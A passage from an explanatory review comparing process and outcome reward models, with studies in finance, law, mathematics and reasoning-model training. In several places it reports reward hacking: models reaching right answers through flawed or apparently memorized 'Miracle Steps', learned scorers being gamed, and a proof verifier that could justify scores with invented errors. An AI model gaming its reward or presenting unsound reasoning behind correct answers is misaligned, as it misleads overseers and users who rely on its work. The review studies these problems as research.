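Each step gets three scores between 0 and 1. The first is a soft Monte Carlo label, a, from eight continuations. A language model gives the second, b, for coherence and logic. The third, c, is the average of two yes-or-no judgements by the same model: whether the step is a valid move towards the right answer, and whether its claims agree with the expert explanation and a set of definitions drawn from such explanations. The combined score is

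r = (a·eᵃ + b·eᵇ + c·eᶜ) / (eᵃ + eᵇ + eᶜ),

which gives the most weight to the highest of the three. The step gets the label "correct" if r is above 0.5.

Although this formula includes a fact check, a false step can still pass if its other scores are high enough. Suppose a step states that bond prices rise when interest rates rise, which is backwards. If every continuation still reaches the right answer, a is 1. If the language model rates the step as fairly coherent, b might be 0.8. The step passes the validity check but fails the fact check, so c is 0.5. The result is r = 0.81, and the step is labeled "correct". Even if it failed both checks, r would be 0.76.

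Zhu and colleagues tested Fin-PRM by its effect on final answers. It beat a simple vote by 5.1 points when it chose among 16 solutions to CFLUE questions, while a mathematical PRM of similar size did worse than the vote. They also used it to choose 1,000 solutions as training examples for another model:

| How the training examples were chosen | Accuracy on CFLUE |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.3% |
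| At random | 43.8% |
| Mathematical PRM, 7 billion parameters | 56.5% |
| Mathematical PRM, 72 billion parameters | 57.1% |
| Fin-PRM, 8 billion parameters | 58.2% |

Most of the benefit didn't require a financial PRM. The Fin-PRM paper's comparison also omits the obvious alternative of keeping solutions with the right answer and ignoring their steps. The paper doesn't report how many wrong steps Fin-PRM catches or how often it flags correct ones.

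*RiskReason* (2026), a test of reasoning about financial risk, shows why those figures would be useful. In one task, a model called DianJin got 24 of 25 graded fields right. The field it got wrong was the amount that a company could pay out, which it gave as $2.4 million instead of $0.4 million. Its average score across the fields would be 96%, but a company that relied on the answer could pay out six times what it was allowed to.

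*RusFinChain* (2026), a Russian-language benchmark, found that models often wrote steps resembling the reference solution but got the final number wrong, especially on complex problems. A program could recompute many of those numbers, so a learned scorer may not be the best tool for this kind of error. *FinVerBench* (2026) asks models to find errors planted in companies' financial statements rather than in chains of reasoning, so finance still lacks an equivalent of MedPRMBench.

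### Law

There is even less evidence in law. In *LegalReasoner*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) present a system that predicts whether a court will support a plaintiff's claim. They describe it as the first to verify and correct legal reasoning step by step. They trained it on Hong Kong court cases from 1900 to 2023, drawn from a dataset of 58,130 cases.

Its PRM learns from three scores per step. GPT-4 scores whether the step fits the facts and proper legal logic, and separately whether it moves towards a judgment. The third score is a soft Monte Carlo label, based on how often continuations from that step reach the court's actual decision. Shi and colleagues use the lowest of the three as the training label so that a good score on one can't hide a bad score on another. The false step about bonds would fail under this rule if GPT-4 noticed the error.

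When a step scores below 0.5, the system identifies the type of error and tries to fix it. If the step misapplies a legal principle, for example, the system retrieves the relevant statutes and earlier cases. If it miscalculates compensation, the system writes a program to redo the calculation.

The full system's predictions matched the court's decisions in 80.3% of Hong Kong cases, compared with 74.5% without checking and correction. Using the PRM to choose among ten predictions gave 76.8%. Finding and correcting errors therefore worked better than choosing among several attempts, although the gain depends on the retrieved statutes and cases as well as the PRM.

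The direct evidence on how well the PRM judges individual steps comes from 160 steps that the researchers marked by hand. The PRM agreed with their marks on 85.7% of the steps and GPT-4 on 83.5%, a difference of three or four steps. The sample came from the training set, so the PRM may already have seen those steps. The paper also doesn't report separately how many errors the PRM caught and how many correct steps it wrongly flagged. If 80% of the steps were correct, a PRM that accepted every step would score 80% without catching any errors.

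The case descriptions may also make the task easier than real legal work. GPT-4 could see the court's reasoning and judgment when it expanded them, so that they would contain enough information to reach the same decision. GPT-4 and legal experts then checked that the descriptions didn't reveal the result, but a lawyer with a new case has to work out which facts will matter without knowing the decision.

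Treating the court's decision as the right answer may also give low scores to sound arguments for the losing side and to arguments that a higher court later accepts. And because the law changes, a step that was correct in a 1950 case could be wrong today.

Some legal models are trained without step labels. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) rewards its model for the right answer, the right format and legal validity, with a language model judging the validity of the response as a whole.

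Shi and colleagues say they don't advocate using systems like theirs directly in courts. Their results measure agreement with past decisions, and Fin-PRM's results measure performance on exam questions. Neither study tested whether clients got better advice.

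## Is scoring each step better than scoring the answer?

Most comparisons of PRMs and ORMs measure only how many final answers are right. A PRM that does no better on that measure could still be worth having if it leads to sounder reasoning behind those answers. The first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, from DeepMind, measured both the answers and the reasoning.

### The case for steps

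Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on grade-school mathematics. One version learned only from its own solutions that reached the right answer. Another learned to imitate solutions written by people, which the team counted as process-based feedback. Raters then checked solutions with right answers for faulty steps.

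| What the model learned from | How it chose among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Simple vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Simple vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then an ORM's scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
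| Human solutions, then a PRM's scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The models in the first two rows gave wrong answers at similar rates, but the one trained on final answers made many more faulty steps. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly found that he uses six a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and doubled six to get the right answer, 12.

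The paper's headline result is that reasoning errors behind right answers fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. The 14.0% comes from another team's earlier model and the 3.4% from a model trained with an ORM, so the drop doesn't show an advantage for PRMs. The differences among the last four rows are also too small to mean much. Raters examined 200 solutions per model, and the 3.4% would be 0% if an error counted only when both raters marked it, or 6.8% if one was enough.

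The ORM did so well partly because it had learned to check steps. Its predictions after each step agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in other fields, where a wrong step is less likely to spoil the answer than in mathematics.

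More recent evidence shows that a model trained only on answers can reach the right ones through flawed reasoning. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, rewarded a small model, Qwen3-4B, only for right answers and then examined its reasoning. They sorted the flaws behind its right answers into six types, such as dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero. In the type they call Miracle Steps, the solution jumps to the correct result without deriving it. In one problem, for example, the model had to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. It tried two pairs that failed, then wrote down the correct pair without explanation and checked it only for n = 1.

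To find out where such answers come from, the team made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of those with other flaws. Some problems came from the AIME competition, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorized some answers, although they acknowledge the evidence is only correlational.

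Larger models had the same problem. The team tested several on 32 questions that the small model had only ever got right through bad reasoning. GPT-5 reached 4 of its 29 right answers through flawed reasoning, and o4-mini reached 12 of its 25 that way. These questions were chosen to expose the problem, and both models are from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence of how often current models do this on ordinary questions.

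Mang and colleagues' remedy was a model that gives the whole solution a single score from 0 to 10, rather than scoring each step as a PRM does. It grades each solution against a checklist for that problem, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had an F1 of 0.69 at spotting flawed reasoning behind right answers, compared with 0.38 for an existing PRM. When the team used its scores as the training reward, Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50. The share of AIME 2024 problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts was both right and soundly reasoned rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini also judged whether the reasoning was sound, which might have favored a model trained on Gemini's checklists, but a manual check found no such bias.

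Both studies support rewarding models for their reasoning as well as their answers, but neither shows that a scorer has to score each step separately.

### The case against, in 14 subjects

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared ORMs and PRMs under matched conditions. It tested a discriminative and a generative version of each, all starting from the same base model. The generative versions write a critique before scoring.

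In mathematics, with human step labels from PRM800K, the discriminative PRM chose better answers than the discriminative ORM, as Lightman and colleagues had found. But the generative ORM slightly beat the generative PRM.

The team then tested the scorers on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in 14 subjects, including law, health and economics. The training data came from an earlier project, VersaPRM, and had about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions, with step labels from a language model. The table shows how often each scorer picked a correct answer from 16 solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

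| Scorer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (simple vote) | 57.2% |
| Generative PRM | 64.3% |
| Discriminative ORM | 65.4% |
| Discriminative PRM | 65.6% |
| Generative ORM | 70.0% |

The generative ORM also performed better overall with four other policy models. On separate medical and legal exams, it beat the generative PRM on solutions from one policy model and roughly matched it on solutions from another.

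Lee and colleagues offer two explanations, the length of the reasoning and errors in the step labels. The first starts from the fact that a PRM has more chances to make a mistake in a longer chain. If the chain's score is the product of its step scores, the logarithm of that score is a sum, and the errors in its terms accumulate. The team proves that the expected squared error in the logarithm is at least

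(σ² − 2kρ) · T,

where T is the number of steps and σ² is the average variance of the error at each step. The term 2kρ allows for errors that partly cancel, where k is how many steps apart two errors can be and still be related, and ρ limits how strongly they offset each other. Suppose the bracket equals 0.01. The typical error is then at least a factor of 1.4 for 10 steps and 2.7 for 100.

The team proves a limit for ORMs that doesn't depend on length, but only by assuming that the variance of an ORM's error doesn't grow with length, and the result follows mostly from that assumption. Also, the theorem about PRMs applies to the product of the step scores, whereas the discriminative PRM in the experiments used the minimum.

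The experiments partly support the explanation. As chains grew longer, both PRMs got worse at predicting whether the answer was right, while the ORMs declined much less. The generative PRM's advantage over a simple vote also tended to be smaller in subjects with longer average chains, with a correlation of −0.61. For the discriminative PRM, the correlation was −0.06, effectively zero.

Long chains also give a model more room to make a mistake and then correct it. A PRM trained to treat everything after the first error as wrong will reject such a chain even if the answer is right. Lee and colleagues tested PRMs on the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that have a wrong step and a right answer, and the PRMs did particularly badly. But some of those solutions reach the right answer without ever correcting the error. Rejecting one of them counts against a PRM in this test, although a clinician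 would want a PRM to reject the chain with the invented AFP result in the same way.

The second explanation is that step labels from a language model contain errors. When the team randomly flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K, the discriminative PRM got much worse. The generative PRM was less affected, but filtering removed much of its training data. The team kept a critique only if it agreed with the labels, and matching the labels on every step up to the first error is harder than matching one verdict. Only 28% of the PRM's critiques were kept, compared with 51% of the ORM's, and critiques of long solutions were the most likely to be dropped. The generative ORM therefore trained on almost twice as many critiques, but this may not explain its lead. Relaxing the rule kept 45.5% of the PRM's critiques and brought their lengths closer to those in the test, but the PRM didn't choose better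 answers.

The winning ORM also uses the steps. It is instructed to verify the solution "step by step" before giving a single verdict. When the team replaced the intermediate steps of some solutions with steps from others, both ORMs did much worse, so they must have been using the reasoning. The winning ORM works without step labels or a separate score for each step, but it takes over 100 times as long per solution as a discriminative scorer.

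### How much can a final answer teach?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, training on outcomes needs only a limited amount of extra data compared with training on steps, even though a label for each step contains more information than one label for the whole solution.

The idea resembles working out prices from receipts that show only totals. If bread and milk cost 5, bread and eggs cost 4, and milk and eggs cost 3, then bread costs 3, milk 2 and eggs 1. In the same way, an algorithm can look for step rewards that add up to the known totals of many solutions. If it uses these to estimate how much reward a policy model earns on average, the error is at most about

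H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n).

Here H is the number of steps (the horizon), and n is the number of solutions in the data. |R| is the number of reward functions the algorithm considers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures how well the data cover what the policy model does.

The paper describes outcome training as no harder statistically than step training "up to polynomial factors in horizon". The extra data needed therefore grows with a power of H, the number of steps. This is much slower than exponential growth, but the amount can still be large. With C fixed, doubling the number of steps multiplies the data this formula requires by eight.

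Coverage is the main condition. If the policy model takes a step in some situation ten times as often as it appears in the data, C is at least 10, and if the step never appears in the data, the guarantee is useless. Covering individual steps is a weaker requirement than covering whole solutions. If each of 20 steps is twice as likely under the model as in the data, the whole sequence is about a million times as likely.

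The reduction in data depends on different solutions passing through the same situations. For a language model, the situation is usually all the text so far, which by the last step includes nearly the whole solution, so the two kinds of coverage become the same. Outcome training would still be little worse than step training, but both could need an enormous amount of data.

The proof also assumes that the outcome reward is the sum of the step rewards. A mark for a correct diagnosis doesn't meet this assumption, because it deducts nothing for an invented AFP test in the reasoning.

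Jia and colleagues also examine which step rewards a developer can safely derive from outcomes. Suppose one step lowers the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.8 and another raises it from 0.2 to 0.3. Monte Carlo labels would rate the first step higher, at 0.8 against 0.3. A step's "advantage" is the change it makes to that chance, which is −0.1 for the first step and +0.1 for the second. They prove that rewarding advantages can lead to the best policy, while rewarding the chance of success after each step can lead to a worse one.

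Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, already gives credit to steps without any step labels. It samples a group of solutions to a problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that this is equivalent to training with Monte Carlo step rewards when solutions in a group begin the same way, even though GRPO seems to treat every word in a solution alike.

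Scoring only the answers can change a step's probability by the same amount as scoring the step itself. Suppose three of four solutions share a first step, and the correct solutions are one of those three and the fourth. The average reward is 0.5. Ignoring a scaling factor, the three solutions change the probability of the shared step by +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, for a total of −0.5. A Monte Carlo scorer would give that step 1/3, because a third of its continuations succeed. That is 1/6 below the average, and counting it once for each of the three solutions also gives −0.5.

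The proof assumes that the algorithm updates the model once per batch and weights every token equally. In a training run with groups of six solutions, 99.8% of groups had some overlap, though the overlap could be as short as one token. Once a solution diverges from the others, the reward for the rest of it depends only on its own final answer.

The example also shows a flaw that Sullivan and Koller identified. The shared step becomes less likely even though it begins a correct solution, and the effect is three times as strong because three solutions contain it. Their fix divides the effect by the number of solutions that share the step. This raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests in three of four comparisons, all with small models.

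GRPO's built-in step reward measures value, not truth, so it can still reinforce an invented test result.

### Learning to check steps without step labels

Training on final answers can nevertheless make a model better at finding errors. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with PRMs on ProcessBench. DeepSeek-R1, which scored 83.5, and QwQ-32B both beat every trained PRM in the comparison. These models differ from the PRMs in many other ways, so the team also trained a 7-billion-parameter base model using rewards for final answers alone. The model got better at finding errors as it got better at solving problems, and on the two easier problem sets its error-finding improved sooner.

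The ability to solve problems and the ability to judge solutions are linked in finished models too. Feng and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 judged 82% of solutions correctly when it could solve the problem itself and 69% when it couldn't. Part of that gap may arise because solutions to harder problems are harder to judge. Either way, the model is a less reliable checker on the problems where its own answers most need checking. When the team had models judge their own solutions to difficult problems, fewer than 10% of the solutions the models approved were right.

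*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to training a PRM. Its method, TIPS, has a model write out its thoughts about a solution, label each step, and then predict whether the final answer is right. The reward depends only on that last prediction. Training on 3,200 solutions raised the ProcessBench score of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model from 60.3 to 85.2, above every trained PRM in the comparison. A related model gained 13.9 points with the written thoughts but only 0.7 without them.

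The paper also explains when this should work. It proves that

information about the steps ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is how much the written thoughts reveal about which steps are correct, beyond what the model learned from reading the solution. On the right, H(D | R) is how uncertain the outcome is before the model starts thinking. H_b(P_e) is a penalty for wrong predictions of the outcome, where P_e is the error rate. The last term is how uncertain the outcome would remain if we knew which steps were correct.

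Suppose two outcomes are equally likely at first, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the trained model predicts the outcome wrongly 10% of the time, for a penalty of 0.47 bits. In mathematics, knowing which steps are correct nearly determines the outcome. If that knowledge leaves 0.2 bits of uncertainty, the thoughts must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.2 = 0.33 bits of information about the steps. On a medical exam, where wrong reasoning often leads to the right option, it might leave 0.6 bits. The bound is then below zero, so the thoughts may contain no information about the steps. The bound applies only to the thoughts, so even when it is high, the step labels that follow could still be wrong.

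The results fit this account. On tasks for AI agents, where a failure may come from something the agent never did, TIPS raised the same model's accuracy at finding the first error only from 43.7% to 49.1%. With an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, outcome prediction kept improving while step checking peaked early and then got worse. Fan and colleagues suggest that this model had learned to predict the outcome without checking the steps properly.

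TIPS also improved the model much less at choosing answers than at finding errors. When the 4-billion-parameter model picked from eight solutions, the training raised its accuracy only from 72.8% to 73.3%. Measuring only how well the model chooses answers would therefore understate the training's effect.

### A right answer or a sound route

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome-based feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process-based feedback elsewhere. If a user only needs the right option on an exam, the correctness of the final answer is such a measure. In that case, Lee and colleagues' results support using a generative ORM, or a discriminative scorer if computation is limited.

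A doctor may act on the reasoning behind a diagnosis as well as the diagnosis itself, so checking only whether the diagnosis is correct is not enough. The doctor needs sound reasoning and a way to check it, and a single score for the whole chain doesn't show which claim to look up. TIPS shows that a scorer can learn to identify faulty steps without step labels, at least where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. The invented AFP result didn't lead to a wrong answer, so a developer who wants to catch errors like that one still needs step labels or evidence to check the steps against.

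## Have they become the default design?

PRMs are an established research topic, and researchers commonly use them to choose between sampled answers. There is little public evidence that they are the default anywhere else. Developers of leading models who disclose their training rewards mostly describe other kinds, and there is even less evidence that medical, financial or legal products use PRMs.

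### From 2022 to late 2026

- 2022: Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compare step and outcome feedback on grade-school mathematics.
- 2023: OpenAI publishes PRM800K, and Math-Shepherd follows with automatic labels.
- September 2024: OpenAI releases its first reasoning model, o1.
- January 2025: Alibaba's Qwen team publishes its lessons from building PRMs. In the same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek releases the reasoning model R1, and its developers explain in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that they tried a PRM without success.
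- During 2025: Researchers publish PRMs for medicine, finance and law.
- November 2025: Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a DeepSeek model that learned from a judge of whole proofs.
- March 2026: Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, write that PRMs "are rapidly becoming the backbone of LLM reasoning pipelines".
- July 2026: Zheng and colleagues present their survey of PRMs at ACL, a major conference on language technology.
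- November 2026: *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, still classes learned step scores as gameable.

Research on PRMs therefore grew in the same years in which R1 and many later models learned to reason without them.

### Research papers

The boldest claims that PRMs have become the default design come from the opening lines of papers about PRMs. Tiwari and colleagues cite three research papers from 2023 and 2024 to support theirs. In their September 2026 paper on TIPS, Fan and colleagues called PRMs "a central component" of test-time scaling (using more computation to answer a question), citing Let's Verify Step by Step and Math-Shepherd.

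These cited works all appeared before o1, so they can't show what developers did afterwards. They show that the methods exist and that other researchers build on them, but none counts how many systems use a PRM. People who write papers on the subject also have a reason to stress the importance of PRMs. Tiwari and colleagues, for instance, go on to argue that PRMs are easy to exploit, which matters more if many systems depend on them.

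Zheng and colleagues list work on mathematics, code, images, translation, question answering, robotics and software agents, which is good evidence of broad research interest. But they write in their abstract that conventional alignment, the training that makes a model behave as intended, is "largely dominated by outcome reward models".

Their overall assessment of PRMs is also mixed. They compare three sources of reward on six criteria:

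| Criterion | Rules | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lowest | Moderate | Highest |
| Detail of feedback | Depends on the rules | One score per solution | One score per step |
| Resistance to reward hacking | Worst if the rules are badly written | Best | Weaker than an ORM |
| Transfer to new tasks | Worst | Best | Limited |
| Ease of interpretation | Best | Worst | In between |
| Range of uses | Limited | Limited | Widest |

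Some of these ratings have better support than others. PRMs cost more partly because someone has to label every step, and Zheng and colleagues point out that solutions average 7.1 steps in ProcessBench and 13.4 in PRMBench.

Their case on reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task better) is weaker. They say ORMs resist it by relying on checks against the true answer, but that describes a verifiable reward. A learned ORM has no answer key when it is in use. They also found that lengths in PRM800K vary more at the step level than at the solution level, with standard deviations of 71.7 and 50.6 tokens, and take this as a sign that PRMs are easier to hack. But these figures describe solutions already in a dataset, not what a model does when it trains against a scorer.

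Zheng and colleagues also raise two problems that more labelling wouldn't solve. As policy models improve, human labellers may mark valid reasoning as wrong because they can't follow it. There is also no principled way to decide where a step ends. In a computer program, scoring every line can interrupt a structure before it is complete, while scoring only whole functions loses most of the detail a PRM is meant to provide.

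Other researchers present PRMs as one option among several. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, August 2026), a survey, discusses them alongside answer checks, general reward models, rubrics (written marking criteria) and measures of a model's own confidence. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use PRMs in reinforcement learning because most existing methods rely on outcome rewards.

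### Choosing answers at run time

PRMs have a better claim to being the default here than in training. Even the developers of R1, who decided against using a PRM for training, write that PRMs are good at ranking a model's best answers and can help guide a search.

But a simple vote needs no scorer, and it matched or beat best-of-N with a PRM in several of the earlier comparisons. A scorer also has less room to improve the results of reasoning models. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME competition with a single attempt per question and 86.7% with a vote. At least one of 64 attempts was right on 90.0% of the questions. The competition has 30 questions, so a perfect scorer choosing among those 64 attempts would have answered only one more correctly than the vote did. A PRM might still have picked solutions with sounder steps, which these figures don't measure, and harder problems leave more room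 for improvement.

Some explainers credit PRMs with the success of reasoning models. ZeroEntropy's *Process Reward Model*, an undated page from a company that sells AI models, attributes o1-style models' ability to think longer about harder problems to a PRM that signals when to keep exploring. OpenAI hasn't published enough about o1 to confirm or refute this, but R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, learned to think longer about harder problems without a PRM. It was rewarded only for correct answers and the right format. During training, its responses grew longer, it began to re-examine its work, and its single-attempt score on the same AIME questions rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

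ZeroEntropy also describes best-of-N with a PRM as a standard pattern in production, but names no product that uses it. A provider could run a PRM behind its service without anyone outside knowing, so the extent of this use is unknown.

### Why DeepSeek decided against a PRM

R1 is the most useful case for testing the claim because its developers explain their decision. In *DeepSeek-R1*, they list PRMs under "Unsuccessful Attempts" and give three reasons:

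1. It is hard to define a small step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to determine whether a step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and people can't label enough steps by hand.
3. A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

They concluded that a PRM's advantages were limited compared with the computation it added to their large-scale training. But they gave no figures for these experiments, and cautioned that their failure doesn't mean a PRM can't help produce a good reasoning model.

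The developers also avoided ORMs for reasoning tasks, again because of reward hacking. R1 is therefore evidence against using any learned scorer for this kind of training when an automatic check is available, but not evidence that ORMs work better than PRMs.

The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), may offer a fourth reason. In it, the developers explain why they chose GRPO, a training algorithm that doesn't need a "value model" to predict the final reward from a partial solution. They argue that this prediction is especially difficult with long reasoning, because the policy model may later revise or contradict what it has written. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels makes much the same prediction, so it presumably has the same difficulty.

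For mathematics, code and logic, R1's main rewards came from rules that checked the answer and the format. Its developers added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, because the model tended to mix languages. For general questions, they used learned models of helpfulness and safety. The safety model evaluated the whole response, including the reasoning, but gave it a single score. None of these rewards measured whether an individual step was true.

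Several secondary accounts wrongly say that R1 was trained with a PRM. ZeroEntropy states that R1's training included step-level rewards on mathematics and code. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a formula for R1's "stepwise reward model" and describes the human labels behind it. Both contradict the developers' paper. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) correctly says that R1 had no PRM, but it omits R1's learned scorers for helpfulness and safety.

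The confusion may come from DeepSeek's earlier work. The company introduced GRPO in a 2024 paper on mathematics that also investigated step-level rewards, and R1 used GRPO without a PRM. Sullivan and Koller may add to the confusion by describing GRPO as a hidden PRM, but they mean credit derived from final answers, not a model that judges steps.

### A learned judge for proofs

Ten months after R1, DeepSeek did use a learned judge of reasoning to train a model, DeepSeekMath-V2. Shao and colleagues wanted the model to write mathematical proofs, which often have no final number to check.

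Their verifier reads a proof, describes any problems it finds and gives the proof a score of 1, 0.5 or 0. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, one with minor errors or gaps gets 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw gets 0. Mathematicians scored the first training examples. During training, the verifier's reward for a score s′, when the expert's score was s, was

1 − |s′ − s|,

as long as its output followed the required format. This reward has a loophole. A verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0 but justify the score with an error that isn't there, and still earn full marks. The team therefore trained a second model to check whether the problems in the verifier's analysis were real and justified the score, and multiplied the reward by this model's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. (The same second model supplied both the training signal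 and these ratings, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.)

The verifier then helped to train the model that writes the proofs. That model also has to assess its own work, and its reward is

R = 0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_Z,

where R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof and R_Z measures how accurate the self-assessment is. Suppose the verifier gives a proof 0. If the model had claimed that the proof was perfect, it earns nothing. If it had admitted the fatal flaw and described it accurately, it earns 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

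DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition in which the best human score was 90. This took a lot of computation. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

The verifier isn't a PRM, because it gives one score to the whole proof, though its written analysis can point to a faulty step. But it shows that DeepSeek's objections to PRMs didn't rule out every learned judge of reasoning. The company accepted the burden of retraining the verifier as the proof writer improved. It also automated the labelling, completely replacing human experts in the last two rounds.

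### What other developers disclose

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert credits o1 and R1 with the first successful large-scale use of verifiable rewards and says that the whole industry soon prioritized this kind of training. Lambert adds that most such training in mathematics and code uses no learned reward model. Lambert helped coin the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", so the account is informed but not neutral, and its description of o1 does not come from OpenAI.

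Lambert lists 26 notable reports on reasoning models from 2025, with a one-line summary of each. None of the summaries mentions a PRM. This is only weak evidence, since the summaries are short and, as Lambert notes, developers may use techniques they don't report.

*GLM-5* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes a general training stage that combined rules, ORMs and generative reward models. The stage was meant to reduce factual errors and invented knowledge, among other faults, which is similar to the aim of a PRM that checks facts. But Z.ai doesn't list a PRM among the three types of reward.

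| Developer and model | What is public about the reward | PRM in training? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, R1 | Rules for reasoning; learned scorers for helpfulness and safety | Tried, not adopted |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeekMath-V2 | A learned verifier that scores whole proofs | No |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | Rules, ORMs and generative reward models in general training | None listed |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 | Explicit criteria for success and tool use, according to Yang and colleagues | None mentioned |
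| ByteDance, Seed1.5-Thinking | Graded comparison with reference answers, according to Yang and colleagues | None mentioned |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | A recipe similar to R1's, according to Lambert | None mentioned |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, current models | Few details | Unknown |

Alibaba, whose Qwen team built some of the best-known open PRMs, shows that a company can do serious research on PRMs and still train its main models another way. Similarly, OpenAI released PRM800K in 2023, but that is little evidence of how it trained o1 a year later. ZeroEntropy writes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported "PRM-style supervision", but it cites no report from either and concedes that OpenAI's details aren't public.

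Developers who want more detailed feedback than a final answer provides also have an alternative to PRMs. *What Broke & Why* recommends on-policy distillation, in which a strong "teacher" model grades every token that the policy model writes. The reward for a token is in effect

r = log(P_teacher / P_policy),

where each P is the probability that a model gives to that token. If the policy model gives a word a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it only 10%, the reward is log 0.25, or −1.39. The formula resembles the one for an implicit PRM.

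There is no separate scorer to exploit, but *What Broke & Why* warns that the reward is only as good as the teacher. This is a serious limitation for checking facts, because a teacher that had learned the false claim about Crohn's disease would reward the policy model for repeating it.

### Products in medicine, finance and law

In a paragraph headed "Industry", Zheng and colleagues write that PRMs enforce "verifiable, evidence-based reasoning" in medicine and finance. They cite two research papers. One is on Fin-PRM, which its developers tested on exam questions. The other is on MedS3, a medical reasoning system whose developers began with about 8,000 human-curated examples and expanded them by automatic search. Neither is an example of a hospital or bank using a PRM in daily work, and their paragraph doesn't mention law.

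In their reviews of PRM research, neither Zheng and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues name a hospital, bank, law firm or vendor that uses a PRM on live cases, or a regulator that requires one. Because they were reviewing research, this doesn't rule out private use, but the wide range of applications in the literature is not evidence of deployment.

The closest commercial example in either survey is Baichuan-M2, a medical model. Yang and colleagues report that its developers used a simulated patient and a system that writes marking criteria to evaluate the model's responses over several turns of conversation. However, the criteria are used to train the model, not to check each step of the advice given to a real patient.

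Better evidence would be a document from a named organization that identifies the scorer, the text it reads and what staff do when it flags a step. Ideally, the document would also report the share of errors the scorer catches and how often it raises false alarms on the organization's own cases. A vendor's statement that its product "verifies its reasoning" isn't enough, because that could also describe a program that checks citations or a general language model prompted to look for mistakes.

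### When there are no steps to score

A hospital or law firm that wanted to use a PRM might not be able to see the reasoning it needs to check. When OpenAI released o1, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and withheld the original. In 2025, Anthropic and Google also began providing summaries instead of the full reasoning for some of their models. Policies differ between models and can change with a new version, so a buyer has to check the current documentation for the exact model it plans to use.

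A summary is a poor substitute for the full chain. If a summary of the teratoma chain said only that "the clinical findings support immature teratoma", it would omit the invented AFP result, and a PRM could not flag it. The summary could also introduce new errors, and the PRM would then be checking claims that were not in the original reasoning.

Open models avoid this problem. Anyone who runs R1 can read its full reasoning, which it writes between special markers before the answer. The user still has to divide that reasoning into steps, some of which are false starts that the model later corrects. A PRM that flags every abandoned idea would flag many errors that don't affect the conclusion.

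Another option is to score the text that people will act on. The PRM for clinical notes works this way, so it doesn't need access to the model's reasoning. A law firm could ask the model for a memo that gives a source for every claim, then score the memo. This would catch a false statement in the memo, but not a mistaken assumption that led the model to leave out a relevant case.

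## How reliable are they outside their training data?

A PRM that does well on the kind of reasoning it learned from may do badly on another kind. Researchers call a difference between a scorer's training data and the data it meets in use a distribution shift. Four shifts matter most for PRMs:

- a new subject, such as medicine for a PRM trained on mathematics
- harder problems than those in the training data
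- a new policy model, with different abilities and habits from the one that wrote the training solutions
- a new style or format, such as long exploratory reasoning in place of short, tidy steps.

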